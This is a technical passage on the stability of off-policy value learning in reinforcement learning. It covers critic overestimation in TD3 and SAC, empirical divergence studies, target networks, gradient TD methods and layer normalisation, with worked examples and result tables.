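An actor-critic method has no explicit maximum, but its updates move the actor towards actions with high value estimates from the critic, including estimates that are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this causes overestimation under fairly mild assumptions. They also measured it in DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated walking robots. Double DQN's remedy made little difference there because the actor changes slowly, which left the current critic and its delayed copy too similar.

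Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here y is the target for both critics, a′ is the actor's next action with a little noise added, and the estimates come from delayed copies. SAC also takes the minimum of two critics' estimates.

Taking the minimum of two critics introduces a downward bias. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) calculates the total bias as μ − σ/√π if the critics' errors are independent and normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the bias is −0.56. If new errors entered at every backup, this could compound to about −56 at γ = 0.99. Two critics that learn from the same replay buffer usually have correlated errors, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be only −0.18. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much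 the critics disagree, while the overestimation depends on how far the actor has exploited their errors, so the two cancel only by coincidence.

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this because they considered underestimation far less harmful. The actor seeks out overrated actions and spreads their inflated values, but it tends to avoid underrated ones. Their tests, which averaged ten runs of a million steps, mostly support using the minimum:

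| Simulated robot | TD3's average return | Without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

An agent that avoids underrated actions may also never learn that they are good. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports underestimation in SAC agents with small policy networks. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum often improved returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) attributes persistent underestimation to large disagreements between critics and adds a penalty to keep them closer. But *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found that taking the minimum did no harm on 20 Atari games, contrary to an earlier explanation of discrete SAC's poor results. Whether a deliberate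 downward bias helps seems to depend on the task and the rest of the algorithm. Offline learning relies on pessimism for a different reason, the lack of data about some actions.

### The 2018 Atari study

The overestimation experiments show that values are often too high, but not how much each part of the deadly triad contributes. The main controlled measurement of that is the 2018 study by van Hasselt and colleagues, who varied four parts of DQN:

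- the bootstrap target, in four versions
- the number of reward steps before bootstrapping, which was 1, 3 or 10
- the size of the network, in four steps
- the replay sampling, in seven versions

This gave 336 configurations, each run three times on each of 57 games, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each.

They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, which limits true values to between −100 and 100. They recorded the largest absolute estimate during training and called anything above 100 *soft divergence*. The test is easy to apply because it doesn't require the true values. But it misses many overestimates, because realistic values in these games are usually far below 100. For example, a network that predicts 60 when the true value is 5 passes the test.

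The four bootstrap targets differ in which network chooses the next action and which one values it:

| Target | Chooses the action | Values the action | Soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | delayed copy | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | delayed copy | delayed copy | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | delayed copy | about 10% |

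Inverse double Q-learning serves only to separate the effect of overestimation from the effect of feedback between predictions and targets. It reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from the network being updated, and it nearly halved the rate. Valuing actions with the delayed copy reduced the rate further, so both effects contribute.

Bootstrapping after more steps had the largest effect. With plain Q-learning, 94% of one-step runs soft-diverged, but only 21% of ten-step runs did. The ten-step target adds up ten real rewards before using an estimate, which it multiplies by γ¹⁰, or about 0.90. In the earlier worst-case calculation, switching to ten-step targets alone would lower the final bias from 152 to about 15.

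With plain Q-learning, larger networks were less stable. The rate of instability rose from 53% with the smallest network to 67% with larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a network with more capacity can keep states separate, more like a table does. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every size. The larger networks still played better.

*Prioritised replay* draws a transition more often if its TD error was large when the agent last used it. This focuses learning on surprising transitions but moves the data further from what the policy would produce. As prioritisation became stronger, soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Weighting the updates to compensate for the skewed sampling lowered the rate by up to ten percentage points. The rise under double Q-learning suggests the choice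 of data matters even after a correction for overestimation.

No run produced values too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often rose above a million early in training and then fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with an extra parameter. These recoveries are better evidence against unbounded divergence than the lack of overflow, because the runs used Adam, which slows the growth of diverging values.

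Unrealistic values and poor play were correlated across configurations, but some settings may have harmed the value estimates and the play separately. Double Q-learning was safer on average, but the configuration with the best median score used plain Q-learning, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

The percentages apply to this set of configurations, which deliberately includes extreme ones, so they do not estimate the chance that a typical project will fail. The networks were small even for 2018. The largest had two convolutional layers and 512 hidden units, and the smallest had 64 hidden units. The runs were a tenth as long as the standard 200 million frames, so they cannot show whether late failures are common or whether every inflated run eventually recovers. Reward clipping made a common bound possible, but it also removed the large differences in reward that many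 real tasks have. Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, so the study did not test an actor that exploits errors in its critic.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

None of the newer studies repeats the 2018 design on current networks, and the closest one uses simulated robots. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC and TD3 agents 612 times with critics 2,048 units wide, eight times the usual width, and without normalisation. They intended this as a stress test, since recent methods use larger critics but usually normalise them. They stopped a run when the critic's loss passed 10⁸ or its average value passed 10⁶. The loss nearly always triggered the stop, when the average value was around 10⁵. This is a much more extreme failure than soft divergence, so the rates can't be compared with those from Atari.

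When SAC made four network updates per step of experience, 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant diverged within 80,000 steps. The runs on each robot differed only in their random seeds. None of the 40 runs on three other robots diverged. Taking the minimum of two critics, as SAC does, did not prevent these failures. More Walker2d runs would probably have diverged with longer training, because values were still climbing in 30 of the 33 that had not diverged.

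With 16 updates per step on Walker2d, none of 24 runs with networks of the usual width diverged in 40,000 steps, while all ten runs with wide networks did. The usual-width runs also used smaller batches, so width may not be the only cause. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, reduced the wide critics' failures on Walker2d from 17 of 32 to none. But in the pairs where neither version diverged, the median return with normalisation was only about a third of that without it.

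Bu and colleagues also found a warning sign that appears early enough to act on. The faster a run's values grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000, the sooner it tended to diverge. This growth rate correctly ordered about 78% of comparable pairs of runs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, the values in the Walker2d runs that later diverged typically still had to grow about 120-fold before diverging. Stopping the fastest-growing runs saved about 10% of the computation on Walker2d, even after accounting for the healthy runs that were stopped. But the threshold for stopping a run needs calibrating for each set-up, and for TD3 the signal was no better than chance.

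## Bootstrapping from a delayed copy of the network

DQN computes its targets from a delayed copy of the network, called a *target network*. In the 2018 Atari study, taking the whole target from the copy made soft divergence much less common. The copy interrupts self-excitation because correcting a prediction can't move its own target until the agent next refreshes the copy. Each refresh still moves the target, so whether the values settle depends on the features, the data and the length of the delay.

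### Copying and averaging

Write w for the parameters of the network in training and w̄ for those of the copy. They start out equal, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent draws transitions (s, a, r, s′) from its replay buffer.
2. It computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) using w̄.
3. It adjusts w to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target, and leaves w̄ alone.

DQN uses *hard copying*, which sets w̄ ← w every m steps. DDPG introduced *soft averaging*, which moves the copy slightly after every step:

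w̄ ← (1 − β) w̄ + β w

With β = 0.005, the copy is a weighted average of past parameters with an average age of about 200 steps.

### A series of regressions

Between hard copies the targets are constant, so the agent is doing ordinary regression, and the semi-gradient update follows the true gradient of the squared error. Kang proves that if each regression reaches its minimum before the next refresh, the procedure is the same as fitted value iteration, which repeatedly fits a formula to targets computed from the previous fit.

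In the two-state example, where the values are w and 2w, equal updating means that each regression minimises

(w − 2γw̄)² + (2w − 2γw̄)²

The minimum is at w = (6γ/5) w̄. With γ = 0.9, the weight still grows by 8% each time the copy is refreshed. It diverges whenever γ is above 5/6, the same threshold as without the copy.

The growth per step is much slower with a target network, though. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and each step adds up the corrections for both states. Without a target network, a weight that starts at 1 grows by 4% per step and reaches about 10¹⁷ after 1,000 steps. With a frozen copy, it rises to 1.04, 1.06 and 1.07, then levels off at 1.08 until the next refresh. Refreshing the copy every 100 steps brings the weight to about 2.2 after 1,000 steps. Soft averaging with β = 0.005 slows the growth to about 0.04% per step. A 1,000-step run would look stable, although its values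 are growing exponentially.

A target network also does not change the fixed points, as Kang points out. At a fixed point, the network's weights w equal the delayed copy's weights w̄, so the condition is the same as for ordinary TD learning. In Kolter's process with 71% of updates on the first state, the regressions still converge to values 3.7 times too high.

### When the delay helps and when it hurts

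A frozen target makes the values in Baird's counterexample converge, because the weights can represent any set of values and each regression can therefore match its targets exactly. From the usual starting weights, the first full regression sets all seven values to their common target of 11.88, the second sets them to 11.76, and later regressions shrink them toward zero. In general, computing the targets multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and an exact fit adds no new error.

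This exact fit isn't possible in the two-state example. When w̄ is 1, both targets are 1.8, but one weight can't give both states the same nonzero value. The best compromise gives the states values of 1.08 and 2.16, so the second state's value rises from 2 to 2.16 even though its target is below 2.

The regressions also have to run long enough. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, tested Baird's problem with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The weights diverged when they refreshed the copy every 1, 5 or 10 steps, though more slowly with the longer delays, and converged with delays of 500 steps or more.

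But a longer delay can also cause divergence. If the second state's feature is −2 instead of 2 and the agent updates only the first state, ordinary TD learning with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.72 at each step, so it converges. A full regression before each refresh gives w = −1.8w̄, so the weight changes sign and grows in magnitude by 80% per refresh. Learning converges if the agent refreshes the copy every 11 steps or sooner and diverges if it waits 12 or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* that it is easy to find small examples where the delay makes learning converge and others where it makes learning diverge.

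### What the convergence proofs add

Since a target network alone can fail, proving convergence requires changing the algorithm or assuming something about the problem. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* adds *ridge regularisation* to the regression, a penalty of strength η that pulls the weights towards zero. When the regression averages over the two states in the original example, the penalty changes the multiplier from 2.7/2.5 to 2.7/(2.5 + η), so any η above 0.2 makes the weight shrink.

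The algorithm also uses two projections, which scale the weights back if they leave a large ball around zero. The projections rarely take effect in practice, but they help guarantee that the copy moves slowly enough for the proof. Linear off-policy evaluation then converges if the features are suitably scaled and the copy changes much more slowly than the main weights. The paper extends the approach to linear Q-learning, even when the policy that gathers the data keeps changing.

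The penalty biases the learned values. A single state with feature 1 and a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9, but with η = 0.2 the learned value is 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 3.3, which is the correct value for a discount factor of 0.7. More generally, Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) argue in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that the method in effect solves a problem with a much smaller discount factor, and so misses the optimal values even with a table. The penalty does bound the error, which ordinary off-policy TD learning does not, but the bound can be loose. In Kolter's process, η = 0.01 would change the weight from 3.7 to 0.03, when it should be about 1.

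Chen and colleagues instead truncate the copy's values before using them in a target. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they cut off anything outside the range ±1/(1 − γ), which contains every possible return. They show why some such change is necessary with a problem that has two states and two actions. Action 1 always leads to state 1, and action 2 always leads to state 2. There is one weight, the features of the four state-action pairs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the rewards are the same four numbers. If the data contains all four pairs equally often, a full regression from a positive weight gives

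w = 1 + (6γ/5) w̄

Above γ = 5/6, this Q-learning problem has no fixed point at all, so no refresh schedule could make the unmodified algorithm converge.

Truncation creates a fixed point. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If the agent truncates at 40, the weight settles at about 12.3:

| | True value | Learned value, truncated at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |
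| State 1, action 2 | 38.0 | 24.6 |
| State 2, action 1 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| State 2, action 2 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The learned values select the best action in both states, as Chen and colleagues found in their simulation, but one value is too low by almost 23. Their theorem allows for such errors, since it bounds the final error by a noise term plus 1/(1 − γ) times the worst error a single regression can introduce.

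The theorem applies to linear Q-learning with data from a policy that explores every state and action. It also requires a step size of at most λ(1 − γ)²/130, where λ measures how distinct the features are and is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, that limit is less than one millionth. The theorem wouldn't cover DQN even if DQN used a linear function instead of a neural network, because DQN truncates the TD error rather than the value inside the target. Truncating the error limits the size of each update but not the size of the values.

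Fellows and colleagues allow neural networks but assume more about the regression. Running each regression to completion must bring the parameters closer to a fixed point, and the curvature of the squared error must stay between two positive limits in every direction. If both conditions hold, a small enough fixed step size and a long enough delay bring the parameters close to the fixed point, though noise in the updates prevents exact convergence.

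The curvature condition is hard to meet. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the error has a flat direction at its minimum. Fellows and colleagues propose penalties that add curvature but vanish when w = w̄, so the fixed points don't change. They argue that a suitable penalty can always make the full regressions converge as well. The two-state example contradicts this if gradient steps perform the regression. A penalty of strength c on the gap between w and w̄ changes the multiplier to (2.7 + c)/(2.5 + c), which is above 1 for every positive c. A sufficiently negative c would bring the multiplier's size below 1, but the error would then curve downwards and gradient steps would move away from the solution.

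They also prove that a target network brings no benefit if the step sizes shrink to zero, as many classical convergence theorems require. With tiny steps, w barely moves between refreshes, so the frozen target is almost the same as the moving one.

The 2024 result by Che and colleagues relies on *over-parameterisation*, meaning more weights than the data needs, so that the regression fits every target exactly. Lee notes that the proof mainly concerns value estimation and makes further structural assumptions. Even with an exact fit, the weights can still diverge if the dataset leaves out some of the next states. In the two-state example, if the data contains only the first state, a single weight fits its one target exactly but grows by 80% per refresh.

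### The joint spectral radius condition

Lee studies when unmodified linear Q-learning with a target network converges. When an agent evaluates a single policy, each full regression multiplies the error in the weights by the same matrix, which is the number 6γ/5 in the two-state example. In Q-learning, each deterministic policy has its own matrix, and the one that applies can change from one refresh to the next because it depends on which next actions have the highest values.

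The *joint spectral radius* is the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of these matrices can produce. Checking each matrix separately is not enough to determine it. For example, suppose one matrix turns an error (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another into (0, 2x). Applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating them can double the error at every step, so the joint spectral radius is 2.

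If the joint spectral radius for full regressions is below 1, errors shrink in the long run regardless of the order in which the matrices are applied. Lee proves that hard copying then converges whenever the period is long enough, and soft averaging converges whenever β is positive and small enough. The step size must also be small enough for the regression itself to converge. The weights converge to the exact fixed point, with no error from penalties or truncation, although the fixed point may still differ from the true values. The main proofs cover average updates, and random samples require a separate analysis of the noise.

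The theorem does not give the required length of the period. Even if learning converges with no delay and with very long delays, it may not converge with delays in between. A radius above 1 doesn't prove divergence, because the agent may never produce the worst sequence of matrices.

A practitioner could check the condition in a very small problem. In Chen and colleagues' example, the four policies have multipliers of 0.54, 0.65, 0.97 and 1.08 at γ = 0.9. Because there is only one weight, the joint spectral radius is the largest of these, 1.08, so the condition fails. A problem with 20 states and four actions would have about 10¹² matrices. One way to avoid examining every sequence of matrices is to find a single measure of error that every matrix reduces. When the values are stored in a table, the largest error in any entry is such a measure, and the radius is γ.

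But building the matrices requires the transition probabilities and the share of updates that each state-action pair receives. Someone who knew the transition probabilities and rewards for such a small problem could compute the optimal values directly, without Q-learning. In a neural network the features also change during training, so Lee's theorem no longer applies. The condition helps explain why target networks work, but it is of little use for certifying a real system. A practitioner can instead compare the values at successive refreshes. If the changes keep getting larger, the run may be diverging, but shrinking changes do not guarantee that the run will stay stable.

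### Slower propagation of reward

A long delay also slows learning, because new information about rewards doesn't reach the copy until the next refresh. Suppose an agent that stores its values in a table learns to walk along a corridor of 50 states, with a reward only at the end. All values start at zero, and the agent copies them every 10,000 steps. During the first period only the last state's value can change, during the second only the last two can, and so on. The first state's value stays at zero for 490,000 steps. Without the delay, 50 updates, working backward from the last state, could carry the reward information to the first.

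Lee gives an exact rate for a table in which every step updates all entries. Each period multiplies the worst-case error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^m. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, this gives:

| Steps between refreshes | Error left after one period | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 690 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 69,000 |

By 100 steps the regression is practically complete, so waiting longer only wastes updates.

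A target network can also hinder learning in neural networks. In *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020), Q-learning performed well on the control tasks without a target network, and adding one that was refreshed every 4, 64 or 256 updates made it worse. In *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022), Piché, Thomas and colleagues replaced the target network with an explicit, tunable penalty on the network's predictions and reported that their agents learned from less data.

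## Following a true gradient instead

A target network delays the effect of an update on its own target. Another approach accounts for that effect in the update itself, so that learning follows the true gradient of some measure of error. With small enough steps, such updates reduce that error on average.

### Why TD learning minimises nothing

An update follows a gradient only if there is a single function of the weights that it always moves downhill. Second derivatives are the same in either order, so changing one weight must affect a second weight's update exactly as much as changing the second affects the first's. TD learning fails this test even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, which leads only to itself. Raising V(2) by 1 raises the TD error at state 1 by γ, but raising V(1) has no effect on the TD error at state 2. *Brain-Inspired Planning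 for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Barnard (1993) with the formal proof that TD updates are not the gradient of any function.

TD learning converges in this table even though its update has no objective. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) offers another explanation of why linear TD learning converges on-policy. The average TD update is a gradient step plus a sideways movement that doesn't change the weights' distance from the fixed point, so convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost unchanged.

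### The Bellman error

The *Bellman error* of a state is its average TD error over everything that might happen next. Squaring it and averaging over the states in the data gives an objective that is zero only when every prediction matches its average target:

BE(w) = Σ d(s) (E[δ | s])²

Here d(s) is the share of updates that state s receives. In the two-state example, where the values are w and 2w and the agent updates only the first state, the Bellman error is 2γw − w, or 0.8w at γ = 0.9. The gradient of its square, leaving out a factor of 2, is 0.64w. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient descent step shrinks the weight by 6.4%, whereas each TD learning step increases it by 8%.

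Baird proposed this *residual gradient* method in 1995. It is stable because it also adjusts the target, but that makes it slow. Suppose V(s) is 0, V(s′) is correctly 10, the reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.9, so the TD error is 9. With step size α, TD learning raises V(s) by 9α and leaves V(s′) alone. The residual gradient also lowers V(s′) by 8.1α, which makes a correct value worse.

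Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, confirmed that TD learning is faster than gradient methods on a problem Baird designed to show this. They also reversed the direction of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral, so that moving towards the target led inwards. TD learning then converged, again faster than the gradient methods.

### The double-sampling problem

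Randomness causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose a game starts with a coin toss. Heads leads to state H, which ends the game with a reward of 10, and tails leads to state T, which ends it with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 4.5 for the start, 10 for H and 0 for T.

At these values, the TD error at the start is 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5 after heads and −4.5 after tails. The average is zero, so the Bellman error is zero, but the average squared TD error is 20.25. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, for a smoothed form of Q-learning, the average squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. In this example, the variance term is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25.

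An agent that minimises squared TD errors can reduce this variance by moving the values of H and T closer together. If it weights all transitions equally, it settles on 7.76 for H and 2.24 for T, even with a separate table entry for each state and unlimited data.

The correct gradient multiplies two averages, the average TD error and the average gradient of the TD error. A single transition supplies both factors from the same coin toss, so the factors are correlated. Every heads lowers the value of H and every tails raises the value of T. With two independent tosses from the start state, one for each factor, these changes would cancel. Baird suggested drawing two next states for this reason, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this requires a simulator, since a record of past decisions contains only one outcome for each decision.

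The problem disappears if each action has only one possible outcome. Even where double sampling is possible, it does not guarantee good results. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) compared a deep residual method with DQN on five standard control tasks. The residual method's learning curves rose more steadily than DQN's, but it generally performed worse.

### Two different solutions

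If the features can represent the true values, those values have zero Bellman error and are also a TD fixed point. Otherwise, the TD fixed point can differ from the solution that minimises the Bellman error. In Kolter's process with 71% of updates on the first state, minimising the Bellman error gives a nearly perfect weight of 0.98, while TD learning gives 3.7.

Minimising the Bellman error can also give the wrong values in the coin game. Suppose someone tosses the coin before the game starts but hides the result from the agent. The game then has two starting states with the same features, each with only one possible outcome. The Bellman error no longer averages over heads and tails, so its minimum is at the wrong values, 7.76 and 2.24. TD learning still finds the correct values, 10 and 0. The agent's data looks the same whether the toss comes before or after the start, so the agent can't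 learn from any amount of data which Bellman error to minimise.

Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier comparisons of the Bellman error with the objective behind TD learning and call the evidence inconclusive. Minimizing the Bellman error avoids some bad fixed points, but the TD objective often gives better value estimates.

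### The projected Bellman error

Patterson and colleagues bring both objectives into one framework using a second learned function, h. They start from an identity that holds for any number y:

y² = max over h of (2yh − h²)

The maximum is at h = y. Replacing y with the average TD error in each state gives

BE(w) = max over h of Σ d(s) (2 E[δ | s] h(s) − h(s)²)

The average TD error is no longer squared, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expression for any given h. The best h(s) is the average TD error, which the agent can learn by ordinary regression. In the coin game, the agent learns from many earlier games that the average at the start is zero, and this learned estimate, h, replaces the second coin toss.

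In a large problem, h also needs a formula with shared parameters, and that formula may not fit the average TD errors exactly. The maximum then measures only the part of the Bellman error that h can represent. This is the *projected Bellman error*, or PBE. If h can be any function of what the agent observes, minimising the PBE means minimising a version of the Bellman error that the data can identify. If h and the values are both linear in the same features, the PBE becomes

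PBE(w) = (b − Mw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Mw)

where M and b are the same as in the earlier analysis of linear TD learning and C is the average of x(s)x(s)ᵀ. This is zero where Mw = b, which is the TD fixed point.

### GTD2, TDC and TDRC

The main algorithms for minimising the PBE learn h alongside the values. Write θ for the parameters of h and α_h for its step size. After each transition, the agent updates h towards the observed TD error:

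θ ← θ + α_h (δ − h(s)) ∇h(s)

GTD2 then follows the gradient of the PBE with the current h:

w ← w + α h(s) [∇V(s) − γ ∇V(s′)]

If h starts at zero, GTD2 can't change the values until h has learned something. TDC, short for TD with gradient correction, uses the observed TD error in the first term instead:

w ← w + α [δ ∇V(s) − γ h(s) ∇V(s′)]

The first term is the ordinary TD update, and the second is the correction. When predictions at s are usually too low, h(s) is positive. The TD term then raises V(s), and the correction lowers V(s′) to offset the rise in the target that shared weights would otherwise cause. In the two-state example, h settles at 0.8w, so the TD term is +0.8w and the correction is −0.9 × 0.8w × 2 = −1.44w. The two terms add up to −0.64w, the same as the residual gradient.

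TDRC adds a penalty that pulls h towards zero:

θ ← θ + α_h [(δ − h(s)) ∇h(s) − βθ]

A large β makes TDRC behave like TD learning, and β = 0 gives TDC. The penalty makes h less noisy. In the linear case, it does not move the fixed point, because the correct h at that point is zero. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* recommends β = 1 and one shared step size, which worked in all the paper's experiments. But in the two-state example with updates only to the first state, the weight still grows by about 1.2% per step when β = 1, and it shrinks only if β is below 0.8.

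### What the theory guarantees

With linear values, GTD2 and TDC converge to the TD fixed point from off-policy data under standard conditions, which for TDC include h learning sufficiently fast compared with the values. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (Kim, Toulis and Laber, 2025) lists six earlier analyses that bound TDC's error after a finite number of updates. All six require step sizes that depend on properties of the environment, which a practitioner usually doesn't know. Kim and colleagues remove that requirement with an *implicit* update, which uses the new weights on both sides of the equation and so shortens large steps. Their bound also relies on scaling the weights back whenever they leave a fixed ball.

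TD learning diverges in Kolter's process when 71.2% of updates are on the first state. TDC would converge in that case, but to a weight of −5.3, which gives values with the wrong sign and more than five times the right size.

The guarantees for neural networks are weaker. The PBE can have many local minima, and GTD2 should reach one of them, but not necessarily the best. An inaccurate h also gives an inaccurate gradient. The derivation assumes that any weighted average of two possible h functions is itself a possible h, which is true for linear functions but not in general for a network of fixed size.

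*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended TDC to targets that span several steps, but at the time there was no proof that TDC converges with nonlinear value functions. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) has since analysed TDC for a two-layer network with bounded weights. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves convergence for a noisy version of ordinary semi-gradient TD learning in extremely wide two-layer networks, under conditions that still allow the network to learn features.

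### Tests on deep networks

Elelimy and colleagues built Gradient PPO by replacing PPO's critic update with a multi-step form of TDRC. It needs a second network for h, and it recomputes its targets after every update because it has to differentiate them. The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units. They chose one configuration after testing different settings with five random seeds, then ran it with 30 more on four simulated robots. Gradient PPO clearly beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, matched it on Walker and Hopper, and ran at about the same speed. Removing the penalty on h, or using GTD2 instead of TDRC, made the results markedly worse.

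This comparison somewhat favours the new method. PPO kept its default settings, while the configuration chosen for Gradient PPO had a critic step size ten times larger. Because PPO learns from fresh data, the experiment also provides little evidence about stability far off-policy.

Their second algorithm, QRC(λ), learns action values from a stream of experience, using each transition once and then discarding it. It needs no replay buffer or target network. They compared it with StreamQ, a recent streaming method with a specially designed optimiser, on the five games of MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. QRC(λ) did better in all five, with 30 seeds per game.

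That advantage did not carry over to full Atari games. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 26 games with five seeds each. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, QRC(λ) scored 3% after both 40 million and 100 million frames, while StreamQ rose from 23% to 44%.

The main obstacle seems to have been that the network didn't learn useful features from the screen, even with a sounder value update. When Nilaksh and colleagues also trained it to predict its own future internal representations, QRC(λ) rose to 62% at 40 million frames, ahead of StreamQ's best variant at 37%. QRC(λ) used the same settings on Atari as on the smaller games, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

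Vincent and colleagues reported the most favourable large-scale results. Their method, *Gi-TD*, trains a chain of five value functions. Each learns to match targets computed from the one before it, and its update also makes its own targets easier for the next one to match. They added it to three standard algorithms and compared the area under the learning curve, which rewards fast learning as well as a high final score:

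| Test | Baseline | Change with Gi-TD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Atari games, 100 million frames | DQN | +20% |
| The same games, with a stronger network, prioritised replay and three-step targets | improved DQN | +5% |
| 6 simulated robot tasks | SAC | +7% |
| 10 Atari games, fixed dataset | Conservative Q-learning | about +100% |

QRC, the version of TDRC for Q-learning, reached only about 70% of DQN's area under the curve in the first test, so a gradient correction alone does not explain Gi-TD's gain there. With 16 times as many updates per step of experience, however, both QRC and Gi-TD did better than the improved DQN.

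These tests used five seeds per Atari game and ten per robot task. The averages leave out the top and bottom quarter of scores, so they can show that Gi-TD typically learns faster, but not whether it prevents the worst failures.

### Why few practitioners use them

Most practitioners still use semi-gradient methods. Gradient methods need a second learned function, which adds memory, computation and another source of noise. In 2020, *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* reported that TDC matched TD learning only when its second step size was so small that the correction had almost no effect. But TDC needs a large second step size to converge on Baird's counterexample. Off-policy updates may also need *importance weights*, which divide an action's probability under the policy being evaluated by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. When the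 two policies differ greatly, a few large weights can dominate learning.

Simpler measures are often enough. Target networks, double critics and multi-step targets need only small changes to existing code, and divergence can seem rare once they are in place. Defenders of gradient methods reply that practitioners have partly achieved this by keeping the data close to the current policy, which limits what agents can learn from. The 2026 results give this argument some support, since the gains were largest with fixed datasets and heavy reuse of data. With only one update for every 32 steps of experience, Vincent and colleagues found that all the methods performed about equally well. TDRC also simplifies gradient methods by removing the second step size, and *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) returns to an early variant that does without the second set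 of weights.

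## Normalising and regularising the network

Gradient methods stabilise learning by changing the update, but changing the network can also help, often with only a few lines of code. *Normalisation* rescales the activity inside the network, and *regularisation* usually penalises large weights.

### Layer normalisation

The last hidden layer of a value network turns each state-action pair into features, and the predicted value is a weighted sum of them. In a ReLU network, features far from the training data grow in proportion to the input. Suppose a feature is 1 at a pair in the data and 10 at a distant pair. If an update to that feature's weight raises the first prediction by 0.1, it raises the second by 1.

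*Layer normalisation* rescales the features of each input separately:

fᵢ → (fᵢ − m) / √(s² + ε)

Here m is the mean of the k features, s² is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The features 3, 1, −1 and −3 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do 300, 100, −100 and −300. Most implementations then apply a learned scale and shift to each feature.

Layer normalisation rescales the features so that their size is limited, which means an update changes predictions for distant inputs less. Yue and colleagues had found a network in which an update moved a distant prediction 4.5 times as much as the prediction being updated. With layer normalisation, the same network's predictions changed most at the updated point and less further away.

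The two-state example has only one feature, so layer normalisation would set it to zero. Dividing each state's feature by its own size instead changes the features from 1 and 2 to 1 and 1. When the agent updates only the first state, the TD error is then (γ − 1)w, so the weight shrinks instead of growing. But the two states must now have the same value. With more features, normalised states can still differ in the proportions between their features.

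### A bound that holds for any data

Gallici and colleagues used this limit on feature size to prove a convergence theorem. Their stability condition requires the sum of an off-policy term and a nonlinear term to be negative. They also divide the normalised features by √k, so that each feature vector has a length of at most 1.

Consider a small change v to the last layer's weights. Let b be the resulting change in the prediction at the current pair and a the change at the next pair. The off-policy term is the average of γab − b², and completing the square gives

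γab − b² = (γa/2)² − (b − γa/2)² ≤ (γa/2)²

Without normalisation, a can be arbitrarily large. In the original two-state example, v = 1 gives b = 1 and a = 2, so at γ = 0.9 the expression is 0.8, just below the bound of 0.81. With normalised features, a can't exceed the length of v, so the expression is at most γ²/4 times the squared length of v, whatever the data distribution. If an activation function follows the normalisation, this limit is multiplied by the square of the function's steepest slope.

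As the network's width k grows, the inner weights' contribution to the off-policy term shrinks as 1/k and the nonlinear term shrinks as 1/√k, so quadrupling the width halves the nonlinear term. A penalty on the last layer slightly stronger than γ²/4 cancels what is left of both terms. The proof also needs a penalty on the inner weights, which can be much weaker. With these penalties and a wide enough network, TD learning converges without a target network, even on off-policy data.

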